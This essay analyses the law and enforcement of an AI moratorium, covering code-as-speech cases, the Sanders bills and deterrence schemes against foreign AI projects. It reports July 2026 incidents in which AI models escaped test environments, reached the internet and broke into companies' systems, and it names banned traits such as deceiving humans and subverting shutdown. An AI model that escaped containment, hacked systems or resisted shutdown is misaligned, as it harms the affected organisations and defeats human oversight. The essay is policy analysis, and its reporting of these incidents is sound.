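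The ruling is useful but weak support for an AI ban. Warren accepted that the government may suppress privately produced knowledge because it would speed up a dangerous project abroad. If other courts agreed, Congress could strengthen its case by passing a specific law on AI research. But the case shows how hard it is to keep a few concepts secret once several people can work them out. Countries that read about the hydrogen bomb still needed an industry to build one. A published training algorithm would similarly be of limited use to someone without chips, but the treaty's enforcers might fail to find some of the chips.

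### Code as speech

A training algorithm usually exists as computer code as well as in a paper. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code with an explanation. The government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and told him he needed a license. A federal district court held in 1996 that code could be protected speech. A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* and struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place.

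The appeals court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the courts never settled the question. The panel had also protected only source code, which programmers write and read, not every program that runs on a computer. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers discuss and teach, but not a model's weights, which nobody reads as a message. MIRI supervised their work but cautions that the subject is outside its team's expertise.

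The Third Circuit appeals court took a stricter view of code in February 2026, when it ruled against the company Defense Distributed in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The company had challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give files for 3D-printing guns to anyone but a licensed manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The court held that the First Amendment protects some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms, 2026). The company had not shown that its files expressed anything.

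In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, leaving in place its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something or only code with further signs of expression. The answer would matter more for a file of training code posted without explanation than for a research paper, which is speech under either rule.

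### A ban on publishing a training algorithm

Suppose a university researcher discovers a training method that cuts the compute required by a factor of 7.2, as the transformer did. She wants to post a paper with her code, but Congress has passed a law implementing the treaty's research ban. This is a ban on speech, which courts view with great suspicion, rather than the compelled speech that cloud companies might complain of.

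A court would probably treat the law as a content-based limit, because it would apply to her paper based on the paper's subject. Such limits must pass strict scrutiny, the test Lu would apply to backdoors, which requires a compelling interest and narrow tailoring. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly a compelling interest if the danger is real. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without requiring proof that they were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that an uncertain future harm can be enough. Narrow tailoring is harder to show, because the researcher could argue that the government should control chips instead, and that the law also covers many papers nobody could use to build anything dangerous.

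An order that stopped a researcher from publishing would be a prior restraint, which must pass an especially strict test. Under the Pentagon Papers case, the government would need to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The damage would plausibly be irreparable, because nobody can recall a published algorithm, but it would not be direct, because someone would still have to get chips and train a dangerous model.

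The government's best evidence would be a calculation of how much the new method speeds up training. Sixteen unmonitored H100s need about five years to do 10^24 operations of training, but with the method they could match the resulting model in about eight months. The paper would therefore greatly weaken a central limit of the treaty as soon as it appeared. The researcher could answer that people already use models of that size without catastrophe. Unlike Warren, who knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, the judge would have to predict what an AI model might do. Mark and Scher think a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence, and note that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

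Instead of banning papers, Congress could require officials to review them before publication. Courts accept some licensing of speech if officials follow clear standards and decide promptly, if the applicant can go to court, and if the government has to justify a refusal. The treaty's flexible definitions would make clear standards difficult to write, and an American court would not accept a veto from Beijing as a reason to block a paper. Congress could also punish researchers after they publish. This would avoid the rule against prior restraints, but courts would still apply strict scrutiny, and the punishment would come too late to keep the method secret. The treaty would not remove these obstacles, because an international agreement cannot override the Bill of Rights.

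A ban on experiments would be easier to defend in court than a ban on papers, since running a training job is mostly conduct rather than speech, and courts have repeatedly upheld rules on what software does. But it would also be harder to enforce, because an experiment that uses eight chips is much harder to find than a publication.

### Who would bear the cost

The case for a narrow ban is that the alternatives would eventually intrude on more people, including the owners of home computers. Under a ban, a few thousand specialists would lose the freedom to do one kind of work, but everyone else could keep their computers. Scientists have also accepted limits on their research before. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to avoid certain genetic experiments until they understood the risks.

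Secrecy can also delay the development of a technology. Mark and Scher recount that American physicists withheld a measurement in 1940 showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement badly, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. If the Americans had published, the German program might have gone differently. An AI moratorium would require keeping many more findings secret, possibly for decades.

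A serious objection to the draft treaty's research ban is that its boundaries are vague. Nuclear restricted data is defined by subject, so a physicist can tell whether she is writing about a bomb. The treaty's ban depends largely on what a finding might lead to, and Scher admits that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. The transformer's inventors, for example, presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so an official might reasonably have approved it as research for a specific application.

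Researchers who can't tell exactly which work is banned will avoid anything close to it, especially if a violation could mean prison. A hospital team might abandon a method for learning from fewer X-rays because the same method could make general-purpose models cheaper to train. Universities might stop teaching parts of machine learning, since the draft forbids teaching banned research. These losses would be hard to measure because nobody records the projects that people decide not to start.

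Some of the lost work would be safety research, which the treaty is supposed to give people time to do. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to make them do what people want, and it also made them far more useful. Under the draft, officials might ban a similar method because it improves general-purpose AI. They could instead classify it as controlled, but researchers would then have to let foreign governments monitor their work.

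Monitoring would also single out people who have done nothing wrong. Officials would choose researchers for interviews because of their field or a former job, and could follow their careers long after they left AI. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Researchers could also come under suspicion because of their nationality. The draft suggests enforcing its limits partly through American rules on "deemed exports", under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can require a license. A laboratory might avoid the paperwork by not hiring foreigners. The Justice Department's China Initiative, begun in 2018 to counter economic espionage, shows how suspicion can spread to scientists. Prosecutors charged several academics with hiding ties to China, but dropped their case against Gang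 Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. The department ended the program a month later and acknowledged that the program had created a perception of bias.

The treaty would add a danger for researchers who have left China, because Chinese officials would help conduct the interviews. A scientist in California whose parents still live in China might have to answer those officials' questions. Article IX lets a researcher's home country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but it gives the researcher no right to refuse.

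## The Sanders bills to ban superintelligence and halt data center construction

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has introduced two bills that would write an AI moratorium into American law. The first, from March 2026, would halt the construction of large data centers. The second, from September, would ban artificial superintelligence and any AI system with traits that could lead to it, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Officials could enforce the first bill largely by looking at building sites. The second more directly targets what supporters of a moratorium fear, but prosecutors and courts would have to decide what an AI model can do.

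### A halt to construction

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers as soon as it became law, even if work had already begun. A site would count as an AI data center if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. Regardless of its use, a site would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplied at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cooled its hardware with liquid. Neighboring sites under common control would count as one, so a company could not avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus into small buildings.

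By the power figures in Sastry and colleagues, 20 megawatts would run a little under 16,000 H100s, and 20 kilowatts would run about 16 in one rack. An official could check both numbers from the building plans and the electricity connection without asking what the computers do. But a definition this simple would also cover some machines that have little to do with AI, such as a large scientific supercomputer with liquid cooling.

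Every quarter, the Secretary of Energy would publish a report on each AI data center, covering its financing, energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The report would not have to include the number of chips or the size of any training run. Someone enforcing a compute limit could use the energy figures to estimate the most computing a site might have done, but would learn nothing else about its models.

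The secretary could check this information and compliance with the halt by issuing subpoenas, demanding written answers, inspecting sites and making future permits depend on cooperation. The bill does not mention warrants, so an owner who refused entry could presumably insist on an administrative warrant, as the owner of a chemical plant can. It also sets no fines or prison terms. A company that kept building would probably face a court order to stop.

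The bill would slow AI development without stopping it, because existing data centers could keep training models of any size. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, the same buildings could after two years train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start. If "upgrading" in the bill includes replacing worn-out chips with faster ones, the halt would gradually restrict existing data centers too, but the bill leaves this open to interpretation.

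The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. One condition is federal approval of AI products before release. Others have little to do with losing control of AI, such as preventing job losses, sharing AI companies' wealth with the public, protecting electricity customers and the climate, and letting local communities reject new data centers. Members of Congress who agreed about the danger of AI could therefore leave the halt in place for years because they disagreed about a condition such as union jobs. A later Congress could also repeal the act without meeting any of the conditions.

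The bill's export ban is wider than anything in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which names five countries. The Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to every country without laws comparable to those on the list. At first the ban would presumably apply to nearly every country, including Britain and Japan. To get American chips, a government would have to pass laws that the United States itself does not have yet. The ban also covers transfers within a foreign country, so it could restrict the resale of equipment that had already left the United States.

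S. 4214 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Sanders introduced it. congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* lists no later progress, and the bill had apparently not moved by December 2026. Voters have been more willing than Congress to restrict data centers. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 data center measures in the November midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so the results are weak evidence of support for limiting AI itself.

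### The containment failures of July 2026

The second bill followed a series of accidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes the incidents that Sanders's office cited. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments belonging to outside companies and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

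Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Nine days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) recounts. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on September 23 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

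Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let the companies continue if their own leaders admit they are losing control. His office added that the major companies had promised to pause if their systems became too hard to operate safely, and that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. The accidents especially support the bill's regulation of systems before release. They happened in testing, before the companies had offered those systems to the public, so a law that regulated only the release of finished models would not have prevented them.

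### Superintelligence and its precursors

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release on the day of introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. OpenAI released a model called Astra on September 3, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that roughly equals people. The first definition might therefore have banned Astra on the day of the announcement.

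Neither document specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Both add a second test, under which a system counts as superintelligence if it is able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Nobody could safely test for that ability directly, so the department would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

The bill covers lesser abilities under the term "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence ...", as quoted in Del Schlangen's November 2026 criticism of the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason. Another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear,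 chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. In September, MeriTalk also listed the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the abilities the sponsors wanted to ban.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and it would count a company's internal use as deployment. This reaches much further than a limit on training. The ban on possession would require someone who had downloaded such a model's weights before the law passed to delete them. The ban on funding could make investors liable as well as engineers.

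### The pause, the department and the penalties

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI systems, which a summary of its sections defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A company with 20,000 H100s could reach it in about two weeks, but the owner of 16 would need about 50 years, so the pause would hardly affect universities and small companies. The precursor ban, however, appears to apply to systems of any size.

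The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor the most powerful systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of scientists would advise the department.

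An individual who violated or tried to evade the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum that Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could force a company that did so to dissolve, which they call the "corporate death penalty". American companies normally get their charters from a state, so requiring a federal charter would also give the federal government one it could revoke.

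The sponsors' summary and press release promise monitoring "at all stages of the lifecycle", but they mention no subpoenas, inspections, warrants or register of chips. They also don't explain how the department would find a developer who never applied for a charter. One way would be to use cloud companies' billing records, since a run of 10^25 operations on H100s takes about 7 million chip-hours, which a cloud company would notice. But such a run lasts only two weeks on a large cluster, so officials would need either advance notice or the power to halt it first and justify the decision afterwards.

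### Whether Claude has the first precursor

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, and estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. The finding shows how the first precursor might apply to a current model. METR worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, using confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. It was confident that the company had not simply sped up the growth in its training compute, but it called the 80 percent estimate uncertain.

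The precursor has two alternatives, and a system with either one would be illegal. Take "greatly accelerate" first. If the old speed is 1, the increase is 0.9, and AI is responsible for 80 percent of it, so AI alone would have raised the speed to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

A prosecutor could argue that research at 1.7 times its former speed has greatly accelerated. Anthropic's lawyers might respond that the company's own safety policy reserves the phrase "dramatically accelerated" for a doubling. That defense would be risky because the policy, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks whether overall progress has doubled and whether AI is a plausible cause, without subtracting other causes. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. The company told investors that it "may imminently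 meet" the threshold.

A stronger defense would question what METR measured. The 1.9 figure describes how fast Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks, which is only a proxy for the speed of research. It also comes from a company that used several models and employed many skilled people, whereas the bill bans a particular system with a particular capacity. The government would have to show how much of the speedup came from the model named in the indictment.

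The other alternative, "automate", does not require great speed. In September Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, up from 1 percent in March. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a given task from a general instruction while people supervise it, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Claude has the trait if automating part of the research is enough, but probably not if the bill means the whole process, because METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the essential stages of training.

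Casar seems to intend the stricter meaning, since he described the target as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". But the same press release also says existing models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI systems the leading developers sell today. He seems to be right, and the July accidents also support his conclusion, since hacking is on the list too.

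The bill would affect far more than Anthropic's research staff because it bans systems based on what they can do, regardless of how they are used. A copy of Claude that only summarizes medical notes would be as illegal as one that designs training runs. A hospital using it over the internet might not legally possess the model, but the cloud company running it would be deploying it. The ban would also continue after the pause. A model that writes good code can usually help with AI research, and nobody can reliably prove that it can't, so the department might be able to grant charters only for specialized systems. Casar said that the bill would not pause all systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from AI, but under this text those breakthroughs would have to come from models that are bad at programming.

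### Fair notice and reckless violations

The Constitution requires a criminal law to be clear enough that people can tell what it forbids and that officials can't enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with past convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence invites similar guesswork, because no one has built a superintelligence and researchers disagree about what would lead to one.

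The comparison is imperfect, because the Court also wrote that it did not doubt ordinary laws that apply a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did, and a jury in a case under this bill would hear evidence about a real model. The list of traits also helps the bill. If prosecutors had to prove one of the six, a court might well uphold the ban on helping to design nuclear weapons, which is reasonably specific. Deceiving humans is a much vaguer trait, and could cover Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019 partly by bluffing.

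The department could remove much of the vagueness by publishing tests with numerical limits for each trait. The sponsors evidently want scientists to write such rules, but the department would need time to recruit them, and Casar promised that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities. Until the department published the tests, developers would have only the statute's wording to guide them.

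Schlangen also objects that the penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In most American criminal law, a person is reckless if she knows of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. An engineer who never intended to build a model that could greatly accelerate research might still be convicted if she knew there was a serious risk that her model could do so. There is a good reason for this rule, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. If the government had to prove intent, a company could protect itself by choosing not to find out.

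Recklessness only partly solves that problem, because it still depends on what the person knew. Anthropic voluntarily published its 26 percent figure and gave METR access to confidential material. Under the bill, a prosecutor could use both to show that its managers knew the risk. Even an investor who bought shares from Anthropic after reading its warning about dramatic acceleration would have had notice of what the money was for. A company that had measured nothing would be safer from prosecution, at least until the department ordered it to measure. The bill would therefore work better if it required testing and gave some protection to those who promptly report bad results.

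The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, avoids much of this difficulty. It would require audits of large developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that did not comply would risk civil or criminal penalties, WLRN reports. Managers would know exactly what the government had told them to stop and could challenge the order in court. The bill's weakness is that the Secretary would have to recognize an imminent risk in time.

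### Banning an ability before it causes harm

Schlangen objects more broadly that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Most law on products and software responds to harm already done. A locksmith, for example, may own lock picks, and the police step in if he uses them to burgle a house.

The sponsors reply that AI threatens human existence and that Congress has to act "before it is too late". If they are right about the danger, it makes no sense to wait for the harm before enforcing the law, because there might be no one left to prosecute the offender. The law already forbids possessing some things, such as nuclear and biological weapons, because of the harm they could do. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill on similar grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.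 Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

This is a strong argument for banning superintelligence but a weaker one for banning every precursor. A nerve agent has almost no peaceful use, so society loses little by banning it, but the ability to speed up AI research comes from the same skills that make a model useful to a bank or a hospital. The chemical weapons treaty lets factories make phosgene if they accept inspections. Lawmakers could similarly treat this precursor as grounds for inspecting a developer rather than as a crime.

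### Who would control the charters

A charter system would let the government decide whether companies that build advanced AI stay in business. The department would be part of the cabinet, so the president could normally fire its head. A president could use charters to reward companies that helped him, and delay charters for those that criticized him or refused a government contract. The advisory board could give independent scientific advice, but the department would not have to take it. Companies could sue over an unfair refusal, but a company that won after two years might already have lost its market.

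The president could also influence how long the pause lasts, because it ends only when the department is fully staffed and has issued rules. A president who wanted it to last could leave posts empty, and one who disliked it could fill them with loyal officials who approved everything. Under this bill, Trump, who has said that his administration will encourage superintelligence, would nominate the person in charge of preventing it.

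Casar argues against relying on voluntary commitments, saying that letting companies decide according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". New drugs and nuclear plants do need federal approval, and Congress has not abandoned licensing despite political pressure on their regulators. Nuclear regulators have more protection from the White House because their agency is run by a commission whose members serve fixed terms. Sanders and Casar could reduce the danger of political pressure by choosing that structure over a cabinet department. Published criteria and deadlines for each decision would also help.

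### Stopping before other countries do

The most influential objection in Congress has been that China would continue developing AI if the United States stopped. MIRI, which favors a halt, estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone stopped. The bill would take effect without waiting for a treaty, make the pursuit of international agreements official policy, and use export controls and cooperation with allies to slow others in the meantime.

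Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control. He told the Associated Press that if Ronald Reagan could negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev, today's leaders can negotiate with China. The example supports a treaty better than it supports this bill, because the agreement Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 had both sides give up missiles together, rather than the United States first. To follow that precedent closely, Congress would pass the ban now and have it take effect when China adopted one.

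A better reply follows from the sponsors' own description of the danger. If no one can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first wins nothing, and a unilateral halt at least removes the nearest source of the disaster. Someone who expects the first builder to control the system will find such a halt reckless. Some groups that worry about superintelligence are also unconvinced by the sponsors' approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach" and has urged an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping.

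In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI are associated with a similar effort to ban superintelligent AI. Perrigo linked the British and American bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The British bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026, and bills from individual MPs rarely pass unless the government gives them time. A British ban would meet fewer legal obstacles than an American one, because British courts can declare an act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but can't strike it down. A vague definition would therefore be a problem mainly for the people who had to obey the law.

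### Casar's narrower ban

On November 6, the day after METR published its assessment, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI. In an interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority in the next Congress and might win Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493. Schlangen notes that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

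Companies and researchers use the term in at least two ways. Some apply it to any use of AI to help improve models. By that definition the practice is years old, since engineers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun told CityNews. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which the British government body published on November 30, 2026, uses the term only for full automation, in which no human intervention is needed.

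A ban on the first kind would make ordinary programming tools illegal at AI companies. A ban on the second would be easy to evade, because a company could keep one employee to approve each step without understanding it. It might also apply very late, because AI will already have done nearly all the work by the time it needs no human help.

A workable law would have to draw a line between the two. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes one starting point, a paper by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They want auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast models are improving, how companies divide their research spending and where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. They also suggest limits on the speed of progress and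 a power to interrupt dangerous experiments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark are among the signatories, both in a personal capacity.

Congress could build a skinny bill on those measurements, for instance by capping the share of a company's research that AI may lead. That rule would be clearer than "greatly accelerate", and it would regulate how a company uses a model rather than what the model can do, so the hospital could keep its copy of Claude. Auditors would inspect only a few companies, so other people would lose little privacy as long as automated research needed a large cluster.

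The measurements are still rough. Anthropic's 26 percent depends on how it divides research into tasks, and a company near the limit could divide it differently. METR needed 11 weeks and the company's cooperation to produce an estimate it called uncertain, while the share of research that Claude led rose from 1 to 26 percent in about five months. A company could pass the limit before an auditor working at METR's pace finished its report.

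Casar had not published a text for the narrower ban by early December. S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 were still in committee in early November, according to Landes, and neither had become law by December 5. Unless Congress passes them first, they will lapse along with S. 4214 when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Sanders and Casar want Democrats to make their ban a top priority, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and Landes writes that the party won both chambers in November. But most legislation needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed, so Casar has a practical reason to look for Republicans who would support a shorter bill.

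## Enforcement against states that do not join

An act of Congress would not bind China, and a treaty between the United States and China would not bind France or India. The members of a worldwide moratorium would need a way to stop a government that refused to sign, or signed and then cheated.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members would deny chips to non-members, then impose sanctions, and as a last resort could sabotage or bomb the hardware. A rival proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), could work without a treaty. Governments would spy on each other's AI projects and threaten to wreck any that seemed too dangerous.

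### Chip denial, sanctions and Protective Actions

Under Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the treaty. They would also need permission from the treaty's technical body to sell outsiders any other chip made by a 28-nanometer or finer process, a category that includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in monitored data centers, though the paper mentions that members could cut this off too.

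Chip denial works slowly, because a country keeps the chips it already has and they last several years. It also depends on China, which makes its own AI chips. If China joined, it and the United States could cut off almost any third country's supply. If China stayed out, denial would only slow China down.

When one member accuses another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, can then demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, chip seizures and military strikes on data centers.

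A member doesn't have to wait for the council's recommendation. Article XII lets any member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that a state, inside or outside the treaty, is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits or is about to. The member needs little separate proof of intent, because the treaty's definitions say that unauthorized development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Evidence of a training run above 10^24 operations would therefore be enough, even if nobody thought the model dangerous.

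The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The emergency exception could easily apply in most cases. Sanctions might persuade a government to close a program, but they take months or years to work. They can't stop a training run that has begun, because 20,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in about 35 hours.

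The council reviews each action afterward. If the attacker was wrong, the council can reprimand or punish it, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The draft does not provide for compensation. Only members can use the dispute procedure, so an outside country that lost a data center by mistake could not file a complaint.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and so keep working itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

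They expect a standoff instead, like mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would retaliate. A country that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either outcome gives rivals a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, so a government that understands this has little reason to start one.

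The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first read developers' messages and break into their phones. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would follow, and then missile strikes, though the paper says these would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be a wider conflict.

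Rivals would look for "destabilizing" projects, above all an attempt to hand AI research over to AI entirely. The paper sets no standard of proof. A state can expect an attack if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the most nervous government with the means to act would make the decision. No court or council would review mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the damage by having governments explain the steps of escalation in advance, build large data centers far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complies.

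Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacking anyone. They say they are describing a situation that already exists, as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence. But they go beyond description when they recommend that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects.

### How certain an attacker would need to be

A simple calculation shows why the standard of proof matters. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected project would produce an uncontrolled or hostile superintelligence, *L* the loss if it does, *C* the cost of attacking it, and *s* the chance that the attack works. A government that only compares expected losses will attack when

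*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*).

A government might think superintelligence would be 1,000 times as bad as the consequences of an attack to prevent it. If the attack has an even chance of working, a 0.2 percent probability that the target is building superintelligence would be enough to justify attacking, in that government's view. The governments most afraid of superintelligence would therefore need the least evidence. The draft treaty's requirement of credible evidence is meant to set a higher standard, but the attacker is the first to judge whether its evidence meets that standard.

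More observers also mean more chances of error. If five rivals each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to attack a harmless project, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would attack is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. Real governments share intelligence and watch each other, so their errors would not be independent, but both proposals let a single government act on its own judgment.

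Waiting for better evidence also gives the project time to advance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that speed up research tenfold. At that rate, if a rival took two months to confirm its suspicions, the project would make as much progress in that time as it would have made in 20 months at the old speed.

### Criticisms of the deterrence scheme

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks one as clear. The paper that proposed MAIM suggests watching for full automation of AI research. But companies approach full automation gradually, as the growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research shows, and a Chinese official could not tell from such figures at what percentage to act.

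MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies another assumption, that there is some level of progress rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. A strike after training may come too late, because the developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. MIRI's own treaty depends on the same assumption, but its low limit and its inspectors in data centers are meant to make the assumption safer.

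Deterrence could also become more dangerous as computer security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also doubt that burying the largest data centers would work, since construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

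A promise to remain vulnerable to hackers is harder to keep. The same paper recommends that developers protect model weights from terrorists, and the security that keeps out terrorists will also keep out some spies. The paper proposes measuring deterrence by the number of critical, undisclosed software flaws that could disable a major AI project, but a company that found such a flaw would normally fix it.

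Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a government may not realize that one was covertly sabotaged. This avoids a diplomatic crisis, but sabotage that goes unrecognized does not deter the government. A government might also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that was not responsible.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into separate claims, which makes it easier to see where people disagree. For example, a reader might accept that Chinese leaders would fear an American superintelligence but doubt that they would bomb a data center in Texas and risk war with a nuclear power.

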